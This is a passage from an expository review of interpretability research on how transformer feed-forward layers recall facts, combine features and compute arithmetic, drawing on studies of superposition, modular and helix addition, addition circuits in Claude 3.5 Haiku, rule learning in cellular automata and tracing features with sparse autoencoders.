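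So the vector does act as a function, because it has a similar effect on many countries. The function is very simple, shifting every country in the same direction by the same amount. This preserves the distances between countries, which suits capitals because each country has its own. It suits relations in which many things share one answer much less well, and the researchers found the mechanism only for one-to-one relations. The original FFN probably recalled the shift itself in response to a question about capitals, in which case the FFN produces the vector by recall, even though the vector then acts as a function.

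Merullo and colleagues also tested cases where the answer is already in the prompt. In one task, the model had to name the colour of an object from a list. If the worked example gave its answer as "silver", the model could copy the colour as written, but if the example had "Silver", the model had to capitalise it. They then removed FFNs, starting from the top layer. In the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM, removing 24 FFNs reduced accuracy by 17% when the model could copy the answer and by 73%, to just 1%, when it had to capitalise it. The upper FFNs therefore matter much more for producing something that is not in the prompt than for copying something that is. Because the lower FFNs remained in place, the experiment does not show that the model can copy without any FFNs.

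### When the FFN selects a fact

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, develop the idea that the facts might be outside the FFN. In their mathematical construction, the vector for a person contains a separate block for each relation, such as birthplace or occupation, and each block holds a code for the answer. The FFN only has to pick the right block. A simple way to do this uses one neuron per entry. Let e be an entry in the birthplace block, either 0 or 1, and let q be 1 if the question is about birthplace and 0 otherwise. The neuron computes

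ReLU(e + q − 1)

This equals e when the question is about birthplace and 0 otherwise. The same conjunction detector could combine "Golden Gate" and "Bridge", but here it retrieves a fact that the person's vector already contains. With N people and R relations, the number of dimensions the vectors need grows only in proportion to R log N.

The researchers then trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects to see whether they would learn something similar. After training, they froze the FFN, invented new facts and recalculated the subjects' embeddings to hold them. The frozen FFN still answered many questions about the new facts, so it must have learned a general way of selecting answers.

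When the vectors were too small to hold all the facts, the models often confused one relation with another. For 16 relations, in 78–84% of errors they gave a true fact about the right subject but for the wrong relation, like answering a question about a person's birthplace with their place of work.

Garcia and colleagues changed a model's facts by replacing its FFN, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues did so by changing the embeddings and keeping the FFN. Both studies used one-layer transformers, so the architecture does not determine where the facts are stored. Their location depends at least partly on which parts of the model can learn. When Ravfogel and colleagues fixed the embeddings at random values, the facts had to be stored in the other weights, and the model needed vectors at least four times as long to memorise 16 relations.

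One study trained linear probes to predict facts from the subject's vector in five pretrained language models. On a scale where 1 means the right answer always ranks first, the average score for facts about people was 0.44 at the input and 0.69 at the best layer. The embeddings therefore contain some of this information, but the layers add more. This fits the finding that early FFNs supply facts about a subject. It is also compatible with later FFNs selecting among those facts, although probes cannot show whether they do.

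### Learning when to recall

A model also has to learn which fact is relevant in a given context. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes a plateau during training in which a model's recall of facts about individuals does not improve, but the attention patterns needed for recall develop. This makes sense if attention has to bring the right cues together before an FFN can respond to them.

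Sometimes the cue is implicit. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a prompt pairs Albert Einstein with Germany and Isaac Newton with England, then asks the model what it should pair with Marie Curie. The model has to infer that the relation is nationality and then recall that Curie was Polish. Nationality is a contextual hypothesis because the examples suggest it without naming it.

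Huang and colleagues studied a simplified version with one attention head and an FFN that already stored every fact. They trained only the attention head, which learned to give equal weight to the two members of each pair and different weights to different pairs. As few as eight training examples were often enough. In the training data, the hidden relation came before the answer, so the model learned to write down its hypothesis first. They prove that the simplified model cannot get more than a third of the answers right without this step.

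Their FFN shows how recalling a fact can depend on combining two features. It has one neuron that supplies an answer for each person-city pair. The neuron's key is the person's vector plus the vector of any relation that links the two, and its value is the city. The activation function squares its input. Suppose Jack was born in Boston, Alice in New York and Bob in Chicago, while Jack works in New York, Alice in Boston and Bob in San Francisco. The input is the sum of the vectors for "Jack" and "was born in", and all the vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

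| City | Non-zero matches | Sum of matches | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| New York | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Chicago | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| San Francisco | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Jack–Boston neuron matches both "Jack" and "was born in", so Boston gets two points. New York also gets two, one from a neuron that matches "Jack" and one from the neuron for Alice's birthplace, which matches "was born in". Adding the matches would therefore leave Boston, New York and Chicago tied. Squaring each neuron's matches before adding them breaks the tie, because one neuron with two matches then contributes more than two neurons with one match each. Boston was already stored in the weights, but the FFN can retrieve it only by combining "Jack" with "was born in".

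### Feature recall and feature combination

Beckmann uses an idealised example, "Michael Jordan plays", to distinguish combining features from recalling stored associations. An attention head first brings "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". There, the FFN's first matrix and activation function combine the two into a feature for Michael Jordan, the basketball player. Neither name alone would be enough, since many people are called Michael and Jordan is also a country. The FFN's second matrix then adds associated features such as "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player". Another head carries these to the position of "plays", where the model predicts "basketball".

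Beckmann describes combination as many-to-one, with weights that specify a pattern to detect, and recall as one-to-one or one-to-many, with weights that specify what to retrieve. He applies the distinction to other neural networks too. A network that reads handwritten digits might combine edges into a circle and then recall that 0, 6, 8 and 9 contain circles. A network can also recall something that isn't a fact about the world, as when "bachelor" triggers "unmarried", or something false.

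However, the same multiplication fits both descriptions. Let w_ik be the weight from input i to output k. Suppose the inputs are 2 and 1, the first input's weights are (3, 0), and the second input's weights are (1, 4). We can calculate one output at a time:

first output = 2×3 + 1×1 = 7
second output = 2×0 + 1×4 = 4

This looks like combination, because each output is a weighted mixture of the inputs. But we can also start from each input and scale its list of weights:

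2×(3, 0) + 1×(1, 4) = (6, 0) + (1, 4) = (7, 4)

The computation now looks like recall, because each input retrieves a stored list and the network adds the lists together. Both descriptions give the same numbers, so we can't use the algebra to decide which is better.

A theorem by Garcia and colleagues extends this problem to the whole FFN, including its activation function. They prove that, under a mild condition, any FFN can be rewritten as a memory of its own outputs on a set of examples. For the XOR network with neurons u and v, two examples are enough: the input (0, 1) with output 1, and the input (1, 1) with output 0. For any other input, the rewritten network compares the neuron activations with those of the two examples and mixes the examples' outputs accordingly. It gives exactly the same results as the original network, including for (1, 0) and (0, 0), which are not among the examples.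 So being able to describe an FFN as a memory does not show that it only recalls stored associations.

One response, which Beckmann considers, is to accept that recall and combination are only ways of looking at a network, and to choose whichever makes a particular case easier to understand. The alternative is to find a measurable property that separates them.

### The connectivity ratio

Beckmann's suggestion for such a property is to ask how far one input dominates an output. For an output feature k, he defines the connectivity ratio as the largest absolute weight divided by the sum of all the absolute weights:

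CR_k = max_i |w_ik| / Σ_i |w_ik|

If the weights are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the ratio of the largest weight to the total is 0.9. One input accounts for most of the total, which suggests recall. If the weights are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the ratio is 0.34, which suggests combination. With n inputs, the lowest possible ratio is 1/n.

Beckmann has not tested the ratio he proposes. He says researchers should calculate it for weights between features, using a tool such as a transcoder, and not for weights between single neurons. They could then check whether high ratios correspond to recognisable cases of recall, and whether the ratios fall into two separate groups. He also expects more recall in early layers, if these produce initial guesses that later layers refine.

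There are good reasons to doubt that the ratio would work in this form. It ignores the activation function and the constant that sets a neuron's threshold. Take the weights 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 again, let each input be 0 or 1, and add a constant of −0.95:

ReLU(0.9a + 0.05b + 0.05c − 0.95)

The result is 0.05 if all three inputs are 1, and 0 if any of them is 0. So the neuron detects a combination of three features, even though its ratio of 0.9 suggests recall. Its activation is small, but a larger output weight could make its effect as large as we like. Gated FFNs raise a similar difficulty because they multiply two readings of the stream, while the ratio covers only one set of weights at a time.

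The opposite mistake, classifying recall as combination, is also likely. "Plays basketball" is associated with thousands of players, and each might have a similar weight to it. The ratio would then be close to zero, although any one player is enough to trigger the association. Beckmann mentions a variant that multiplies each weight by the strength of its input in a particular text. This would help here, because the ratio becomes 1 if Michael Jordan is the only active player feature. But it would not fix the problem with thresholds. In the three-input example, the variant still gives 0.9 when all inputs are present.

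Recall is harder to identify when inputs are correlated. A transcoder might represent Michael Jordan with three features that are always active together, each with the same weight to "plays basketball". The ratio would be a third in either version. If any one of the three features could trigger the association alone, this would still be recall. To test that, researchers would have to switch off some of the features while leaving others on, which could put the model into a state it never otherwise reaches.

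The ratio also depends on how many inputs there are and how we scale them. One weight of 1 and 9,999 weights of 0.001 give a ratio of only about 0.09, even if few of the small weights ever matter. If we halve the numbers that represent one feature and double its weights, the ratio changes even though the network behaves exactly the same.

It may be better to measure what the FFN does than to inspect its weights. For two input features, let f(1,1) be the strength of an output feature when both are present, f(1,0) and f(0,1) its strength when only one is, and f(0,0) its strength when neither is. The quantity

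f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

is zero if the two features simply add their separate effects. For the detector that responds to "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together, it is 1. In Pavlick's sentence about cats, a value of zero for "milk" would mean that "cats" and "drink" each contributed their own association. A positive value would mean that the FFN had responded to the two together.

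## Features and answers computed rather than looked up

One neuron can detect "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together, but a model cannot have a separate neuron for every pair of features it might combine. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs, far more than the number of neurons in an FFN. If FFNs create many features by combining others, each neuron must take part in many combinations.

### Many conjunctions from few neurons

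*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how a single FFN can do this when only a few features are active at a time. Each neuron reads a random selection of features with weight 1 and adds a constant of −1, so it becomes active when at least two of its features are present. No neuron is dedicated to a particular pair, so checking whether two features are both present means averaging the outputs of the neurons that read both.

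Suppose ten neurons read both "Golden Gate" and "Bridge". If these are the only active features, each of the ten outputs 1 and the average is 1. If the active features are "Bridge" and "ferry", only those of the ten that also read "ferry" respond. If there is one such neuron, the average is 0.1. If all three features are active, that neuron outputs 2 and the average is 1.1. With enough neurons and few active features, the average stays close to 0 or 1. The average is a weighted sum, so the FFN's output matrix can compute it.

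When the m input features share directions in superposition, the construction needs roughly √m neurons to make all the pairwise conjunctions readable. This estimate leaves out powers of log m, which can be enormous. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the bound for an easier version of the task contains log₂⁸ m, which is about 25 billion for a million features. The result therefore describes how the number of neurons needed grows with m, not how many conjunctions a real FFN holds. It also assumes that features are either on or off and that few are on at once, and Hänni and colleagues say it is unclear how many features in real networks are like this.

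Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, found an upper limit by counting. Suppose that training must be able to make a network compute any chosen list of M conjunctions, in any order. There are M! possible orders, and specifying one takes log₂(M!) bits, or about M log₂ M. A network with n neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers has about n² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, n² must grow at least as fast as M log M, which gives

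M = O(n² / log n)

The limit holds even if the network is allowed to make some errors. Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to this limit, computes every conjunction exactly, and can pass its results to another network of the same kind. The basic version allows only two features to be active at a time.

If W = n² is the number of weights, this limit grows in proportion to W / log W. The number of facts that the FFN designed by Garcia and colleagues can store grows at the same rate, so computing a feature need not take more weights than storing a fact. But conjunctions cover many more inputs than stored facts do. There are about 166 million ways to choose three active features from a thousand, and a network that memorised the right output for each would need an entry for every one. Adler and Shavit show that memorising inputs is much less efficient than computing the conjunctions,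 even when only two features are active.

Hänni and colleagues compute about m²/2 conjunctions from √m neurons. This is consistent with the limit because their network always computes the complete set of pairs, so its weights don't have to specify which ones. To compute over many layers in a row, their design needs extra layers to correct accumulated errors, and a network of width d can then handle about d^1.5 features per layer. Adler and Shavit's design handles nearly d². *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes the difference to what each layer passes on, which is an approximate value in Hänni and colleagues' design and a value rounded to 0 or 1 in Adler and Shavit's. According to the survey, rounding isn't enough to explain the difference, since any approximate value with an error below one half becomes exact once rounded, and the two results also cover different tasks and different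 sets of inputs.

*The Ball and the Box* (2026) calculates that, for conjunctions, setting a neuron's threshold at the midpoint instead of the best value reduces the number of features a layer can handle from m to m^(1/4), for example from 100 million to 100.

People designed the networks described so far. Whether training finds such solutions is less certain, and the survey describes a dispute about it. In one experiment, a network with 50 hidden neurons learned to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 inputs. It outperformed a network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Other researchers then found that a random embedding had slightly mixed the inputs, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing.

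*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports a version without the mixing. A network trained to minimise squared errors still learned half the inputs and ignored the others. A network trained to minimise the fourth power of the errors learned all 100 about equally well, using five to seven neurons for each input and each neuron for ten to twelve inputs. This makes sense because the fourth power penalises large errors more. Errors of 0 and 2 have the same sum of squares as two errors of √2, but their fourth powers add up to 16 instead of 8. Language models aren't trained to minimise either quantity, so the experiment shows that training can produce shared computation, but not that it does so in language models.

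A probe cannot settle the question either, because a wide enough FFN with random weights makes the answers readable, as it does for XOR. Hänni and colleagues proved this for all pairwise conjunctions at once.

### Adding on a clock

Arithmetic is a better test because researchers can follow a specific answer through the network and check sums that were missing from training. The best-known early example is *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap around as hours do on a clock. The network was trained on 30% of the possible pairs. It first memorised them and much later became accurate on the rest.

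The researchers found that the network represented each number as angles on several circles. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Adding the angles gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. If w is the angle per unit, a network that stores sines and cosines can add angles with the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

For 9 and 5, the right-hand side is 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the cosine of 60°. The network then gives each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer. On a single circle with 113 positions, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbour 0.998, and scores that close are hard to tell apart. The network therefore uses several circles with different values of w and adds the scores.

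The products in the identity depend on both numbers and cannot be replaced by a sum of one contribution from a and another from b, so computing them requires combining features, not only recall. The network also could not have looked up complete answers for pairs it had never seen.

However, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) note in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that neither they nor Nanda's team could isolate the multiplication itself. The paper also mentions that other small transformers solve the same task with a different method, called "Pizza", in which FFNs perform a kind of numerical integration.

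*Assign and Add* (2026) studies a transformer that adds numbers either written directly in the prompt or assigned to variables earlier in it. Attention in the second layer retrieves the values, and that layer's FFN is critical for adding them. The FFN's input is very similar in both cases, which suggests that the same circuit adds the numbers whether they were written directly or assigned to variables.

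### How language models add

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and their method may be less tidy than the clock algorithm. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models, including GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, on problems such as "226 − 68 =". A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and FFNs in the middle and late layers then produce the answer. In Llama 3 8B, a linear probe could not reliably read the answer from the last position until layer 16.

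Most of the models' performance required only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%. Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One activated for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to such a pattern. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

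Many weak clues can together identify one answer. Suppose a model is computing 226 − 68. If one neuron raises the scores of results from 150 to 180, another raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises the scores of results below 165, only 158 is raised by all three. The last step only adds these scores, just as separate associations with "cats" and "drink" could add up to favour "milk". But computing each clue often requires combining the inputs. Neither 226 nor 68 alone determines whether the result is between 150 and 180, so a neuron that detects this range has to respond to both.

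Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for a more unified method in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. The researchers found that the models represent a number a approximately as a combination of

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first component is a line that orders numbers by size, and the others are circles. A number's position on the circle with T = 10, for instance, gives its last digit. A line and a circle combine to make a helix, so the researchers call the structure a generalised helix.

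To test whether the models use the helix, they replaced a number's vector with its fitted helix and measured how much this restored the right answer. The helix worked nearly as well as the original vector. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for a and b to the last position. FFNs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and later FFNs turn it into the answer. Because the helix for the sum is absent before these FFNs act, this is good evidence that FFNs compute a new feature.

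Kantamneni and Tegmark think the FFNs rotate the helices like the hands of a clock, but they did not observe the rotation. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama, perhaps because its FFNs are gated. For some other calculations, such as multiplying by 1.5, a general-purpose summary of the same size captured more of what the models used than the helix did.

These results are compatible with a bag of heuristics. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 8 could be one of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics, or it could be reading the circle with T = 10. It is still unclear how the sum's last digit is first represented on that circle, since computing it by rotation and looking it up in a table of 100 digit pairs would give identical results.

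### Working through 36 + 59

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found something closer to tables in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the model's FFNs with a form of transcoder and traced which features influenced one another. For 36 + 59, the model works out the approximate size of the answer and its last digit in parallel.

| Step | What happens for 36 + 59 | Kind of operation |
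|---|---|---|
| Describe the numbers | 36 is about 36 and ends in 6; 59 is about 60 and ends in 9 | Recall of a number's properties |
| Bring them together | The descriptions reach the position of "=" | Attention |
| Find the last digit | 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5 | Small lookup table |
| Estimate the size | About 36 and about 60 give a sum of about 92 | Coarse lookup table |
| Choose the answer | 95 is near 92 and ends in 5 | Combining the two results |

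The digit table needs at most 100 entries, or 55 if the order of the numbers doesn't matter. To use the entry for 6 and 9, the model must detect a conjunction, that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. It then recalls that the sum ends in 5.

The model has no separate step for carrying the one. Adding the tens digits, 3 and 5, would put the answer in the eighties, but the model estimates the sum at 92, and the nearest number to 92 with the right last digit is 95. The estimate has to be fairly accurate, because an estimate of 89 would have made 85 the nearest number ending in 5, and the answer would have been ten too low.

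Similar features appear without transcoders. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) examined Llama 3.1 8B on the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found the same types of feature in individual FFN neurons. One neuron in layer 21 tracks the last digit of the sum. The digit features are therefore less likely to be artifacts of the transcoder or peculiar to Claude.

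Other intermediate features are harder to name. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes a model that does arithmetic with three numbers, A, B and C. Setting the output of the FFN in layer 20 to zero reduced accuracy from 100% to 73.7%, even though that output did not resemble the final answer or any of the sums A + B, A + C and B + C. By contrast, the output of the FFN in layer 31 pointed strongly towards the answer but was redundant. A feature that looks like the answer may therefore matter less than one that matches no step a person would write down.

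### A rule with one case missing

When a language model does arithmetic, there is always some doubt about whether its training data contained the answer. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, avoided this problem by training small transformers on a cellular automaton with a known rule. The automaton is a row of 101 cells, each 0 or 1, that all update together at each step. A cell becomes 1 if there is an odd number of 1s among itself and its two neighbours, and 0 otherwise. This rule is XOR extended from two inputs to three.

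Three cells can form eight patterns, and Gray withheld the answer for one of them. Whenever that pattern occurred, at any step, training ignored the model's prediction for the cell, so the model never received the right answer for it directly.

XOR makes it impossible to guess the missing answer from similar cases. Suppose the missing pattern is 111, whose answer is 1:

| Cells changed | Patterns | Answer |
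|---|---|---|
| One | 011, 101, 110 | 0 |
| Two | 001, 010, 100 | 1 |
| Three | 000 | 0 |

All three of the most similar patterns have the wrong answer. If all seven vote equally, the wrong answer still wins by four to three. Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the weights given to patterns that differ in one, two or three cells. The support for the right answer minus the support for the wrong one is

3w₂ − 3w₁ − w₃

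This cannot be positive if more similar patterns get at least as much weight as less similar ones. Gray proved comparable results for several standard prediction methods, including kernel methods and Random Forests. In the tests on the three cells, these methods scored 0% on the missing pattern. A Random Forest that received the whole starting row got every visible case right but only 0.2–0.4% of the missing ones.

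The transformer could do better because it learned to predict four steps in a row, using its prediction for each step as the input for the next. A wrong answer for 111 at the first step puts an error in the input for the second, which can cause wrong predictions for neighbouring cells that do count in training. Training can then correct the first mistake because it contributed to the later ones.

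Gray treated the rows as a set of equations and found that one step left the missing answer undetermined, while two steps determined it in every sample. The training data therefore contained the answer in Shannon's sense, but only indirectly, so the model had to compute it during training.

With 50 passes through the data, only 8 of 80 runs recovered the missing answer, which required at least 70% accuracy. Gray then trained models for 220 passes on the six patterns that had never succeeded, and 47 of 60 runs recovered it. Accuracy on the missing patterns in these longer runs averaged 71.5%, and the best models reached 100%.

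Each missing answer is either 0 or 1, so a model that settled on one at random would be right half the time. Luck cannot explain the main result, because all ten runs succeeded on each of four of the six patterns, which would happen by chance about once in a trillion attempts. On the other two patterns, only 7 of 20 runs succeeded, which luck could explain.

Gray also tested rules with larger neighbourhoods, in which each cell depends on five cells, giving 32 patterns. On one such rule, all ten runs succeeded with eight patterns hidden, averaging 96.7% accuracy. A model trained to predict only a single step scored 63.1%, about what it would have got by always giving the most common answer among the hidden patterns. Hiding half of the patterns also prevented recovery, presumably because the visible ones no longer provided enough evidence. The proof that similarity must fail does not cover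 this rule.

### Where the XOR answer appears

In the successful models, attention and FFNs seem to perform different parts of the computation. A linear probe read the XOR of the three cells with 51.6% accuracy at the input, 56.8% after the first layer and 98.4% after the second. The neighbours' values became partly readable after the first layer. In the second layer's FFN, one neuron's activation averaged 1.00 when the XOR was 1 and 0.00 when it was 0.

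Gray proved that a single transformer block can implement any rule of this kind. Attention copies the two neighbouring values to the cell's position, and an FFN with eight neurons computes the answer. Each neuron detects one of the eight patterns, and its output weight sets whether the answer is 0 or 1.

This FFN is a lookup table with eight entries. Trained models may work differently, since Gray's analysis shows that they compute XOR but not that they do it this way. If they do use such a table, the new knowledge came from training, which filled in an entry that no example had supplied, and the FFN then only has to look it up.

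A further experiment comes closer to forming a hypothesis from context. Gray trained another small transformer on chains of two operations, chosen from seven that act on the binary digits of whole numbers. The prompt contains five numbers, a, b, c, d and u, but does not name the operations. They must satisfy

(a op₁ b) op₂ c = d

If the first four numbers are 21, 38, 1 and 51, only XOR followed by OR fits. The model has to name both operations, then apply the second to u and the result of the first. If u is 8, the final answer is 59.

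Gray trained the model on 48 of the 49 possible pairs of operations and repeated the experiment with each pair withheld in turn. Accuracy on the withheld pair averaged 41.8%, compared with 4.3% for the best standard method, and ranged from 9.2% to 73.2% across pairs. When the model gave only the names of the operations, without intermediate results, accuracy fell by half or more on three of the four pairs that Gray examined closely.

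The operations qualify as contextual hypotheses because the model can infer them from the numbers without being told them, and it uses them to calculate the answer. Changing c and d to fit a different second operation usually changed the model's second operation but not its first. However, the model had seen each operation in training, and only the combination was new.

Both experiments used transformers with very few layers and rules without exceptions. The cellular automaton model succeeded reliably only with an unusual form of training, in which it passed probabilities from one step to the next. When it passed on values rounded to 0 or 1 instead, it still recovered the missing answer in 10 of 60 runs on another three-cell rule, even though the most similar patterns pointed to the wrong answer. The operation chains used ordinary training. Gray's results refute the claim that transformers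 can only interpolate between similar examples. They don't show how often large language models learn missing rules this way, since natural text contains many more clues, but less consistent ones.

### What survives when memorised material is removed

Another way to separate calculation from memory is to damage a model's memory and test which other abilities suffer. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this with OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. Their method uses curvature, which here measures how sharply the model's errors increase when its weights change in a certain direction.

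Changing a direction that many texts rely on causes errors across all of them, so its average curvature is high. Average curvature is low for a direction that helps the model recite one passage, because changing it greatly affects that passage but hardly affects others. The researchers therefore expected to find memorised passages in the low-curvature directions.

They wrote each FFN weight matrix W as a sum of simple components:

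W = Σ C_ij u_i v_jᵀ

C_ij is the strength of the component that connects v_j, a direction in the matrix's input, to u_i, a direction in its output. The component's approximate curvature is λ_i μ_j, where μ_j measures how strongly typical inputs vary along v_j, and λ_i measures how sensitive the model's errors are to changes along u_i. The researchers kept the highest-curvature components, which together made up 60% of the total curvature, and removed the rest. They did this only to the two input matrices of the FFNs in layers 23, 24 and 25.

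Before the edit, the model could complete 99.9% of a set of memorised passages word for word. Afterwards it could complete 3.4%. On famous historical quotations, which the researchers had not used to choose the edit, the figure fell to 16.1%. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Its other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
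|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The edit damaged arithmetic more than factual recall. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as before and correctly found that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but then added them up to 220 instead of 260. The model retained common facts, such as a country's largest city, much better than rare ones, such as a company's chief executive.

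Merullo and colleagues consider two explanations. The model may have memorised its sums, or exact calculation might need specialised directions that the model uses for few other texts. Such directions would have low average curvature even if they belonged to a genuine algorithm. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities, because a digit table and a precise rotation would both be narrow mechanisms. The results do suggest that arithmetic depends on different weights from logical reasoning.

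Logical reasoning survived the edit, which shows that it does not depend much on the removed components. This does not show that the remaining FFN components carry it out, because the edit left attention and all the other FFNs unchanged, and either could have done the reasoning.

### Do composed lookups count as generation?

One can argue that a model produces nothing new when it adds 36 and 59. It learned in training that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5, and that about 36 plus about 60 is about 92. It retrieves both results and picks the number that fits both. On this view, combining memorized results is still recall, and the FFN is a lookup table that is harder to recognize. The eight-neuron FFN for XOR supports this argument because it answers every case correctly and is only a lookup table.

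On the opposing view, a composition can produce results that none of its parts contain. The number 95 does not appear in the digit table. A table of all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 would need 10,000 entries, whereas the digit table has 100 and can be used to compute every one of those sums. A child who adds two unfamiliar twenty-digit numbers on paper also looks up small sums and carries, yet nobody would say the child remembered the total.

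How far a model can extend its computation to new cases depends on how general its method of composition is. The school method works for numbers of any length because the child can repeat the same steps. A model that estimates sizes from a coarse table may fail on numbers larger than those the table covers. The three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark tested had more trouble with larger numbers even below 100, which fits a method with limited range. Those models are small and old by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about how far the best current models can extend their methods.

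The view that FFNs produce features that were not in their input is more convincing. The feature "ends in 5" depends jointly on the last digits of both numbers, and the helix for a sum appears only after certain FFNs have acted. These features are still absent from the input even though their components are stored in the weights, but that storage does limit what the model has generated. The estimate "about 92" is a hypothesis formed from context, and the model uses the last digit to help turn it into an answer, but it learned the procedure in training.

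## Measuring where new features enter a model

The feature "ends in 5" appears after particular FFNs in one model during one kind of task. Researchers have to survey a whole model on ordinary text to find out how often FFNs introduce features and in which layers. Some match features between neighbouring layers, some measure how much information components carry jointly, and others compare vectors just before and after an FFN. Each method measures something slightly different from the arrival of a new feature.

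### Tracing a feature back to its source

*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) traced features through Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with 26 layers, by comparing the dictionaries, or sets of feature directions, of sparse autoencoders. Each layer had separate dictionaries for the residual stream entering it, the attention output, the FFN output and the residual stream leaving it.

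Let f be the direction of a feature in the stream leaving a layer, and let w_k be the directions in one of the other three dictionaries, all with length 1. The feature's match score for that dictionary is

s = max over k of (f · w_k)

This is the cosine of the angle between f and the closest direction in the dictionary. It is 1 if the two directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Laptev and colleagues interpret the scores as follows:

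| Match in the entering stream | Match in the FFN or attention output | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The layer passed the feature on |
| High | High | The layer modified an existing feature |
| Low | High | The layer created the feature |
| Low | Low | Matching cannot explain the feature |

The threshold for a high score varies by layer, and changing it can change how a feature is classified. One layer 7 feature in a trail about particle physics has a score of 0.82 with an FFN feature about datasets and measurements, and 0.30 with a feature about dark matter in the stream entering the layer. A later feature on the same trail, in layer 17, has corresponding scores of 0.79 and 0.48. Laptev and colleagues classify both as modified. But in their steering experiments, they end a trail when the match in the stream falls below 0.5, and by that standard both features would be new.

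To survey the model, they picked five random tokens from each of 1,000 samples of web pages, children's stories, mathematical texts and Python code. For every active feature in the stream, they checked whether its closest match in each of the three sources was also active. They labelled a feature as coming from the FFN, for instance, if only its FFN match was active, and as "from nowhere" if none of its matches was active.

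The largest group of features came "from nowhere". In layers 0 to 5, most features came either from nowhere or from the entering stream. The proportions were fairly stable in layers 6 to 15. The share that came only from the FFN rose around layer 18 and then declined, while the share from the entering stream grew. Later layers therefore seem to create fewer features and pass on more existing ones.

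Few features came from attention in Gemma, but Laptev and colleagues suspect this was because they had not trained their attention dictionaries well enough. When they repeated the survey on a Llama model with another team's dictionaries, attention features were prominent, though the change across layers was broadly similar. The Gemma results therefore do not show that FFNs introduce more features than attention.

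The researchers also tested whether the matched features caused the target feature to activate. In layers 6, 12 and 18, they removed a matched feature from the relevant vector by subtracting its direction multiplied by its activation, and checked whether the target switched off. Removing the closest match worked much more often than removing one chosen at random from the five closest. When a target had several active sources, they usually had to remove all of them to switch it off. Even then, the target often stayed active with no apparent source, so the method misses some causes.

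A feature that comes from the FFN could arise by recall or by combination, and this method gives both the same label.

### Whether the dictionary creates the novelty

A feature can also look new because two dictionaries describe the same vector differently. Suppose the stream represents "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" as two directions at right angles, and a layer leaves both unchanged. The dictionary before the layer has a feature for each. The dictionary after it has a single feature for the pair, since training rewards descriptions with fewer active features. That feature's direction is (1, 1)/√2, so its cosine with each earlier feature is 1/√2, or about 0.71. If a high match means a cosine of 0.8 or more, the feature wrongly counts as absent from the entering stream.

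*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) compares features by when they are active, and treats two as the same only if their activations have a correlation of at least 0.95. By this rule, more than half of the features appear or disappear at each layer, rising to 80% in later layers. This seems to conflict with Laptev and colleagues' finding that later layers mostly pass features on. The strict threshold may explain some of the difference, because a feature with a 0.9 correlation to its predecessor would count as new.

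Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, avoided mismatched dictionaries by training one dictionary on the residual streams of all layers. They expected features to stay active in later layers once they had switched on. On any given token, however, many features were active in only one layer, even though the vectors in neighbouring layers were similar. This may also be partly an artefact of their autoencoder, which usually kept only the 32 strongest features for each vector. A feature could drop out because others had become stronger, even though its direction was still present in the stream.

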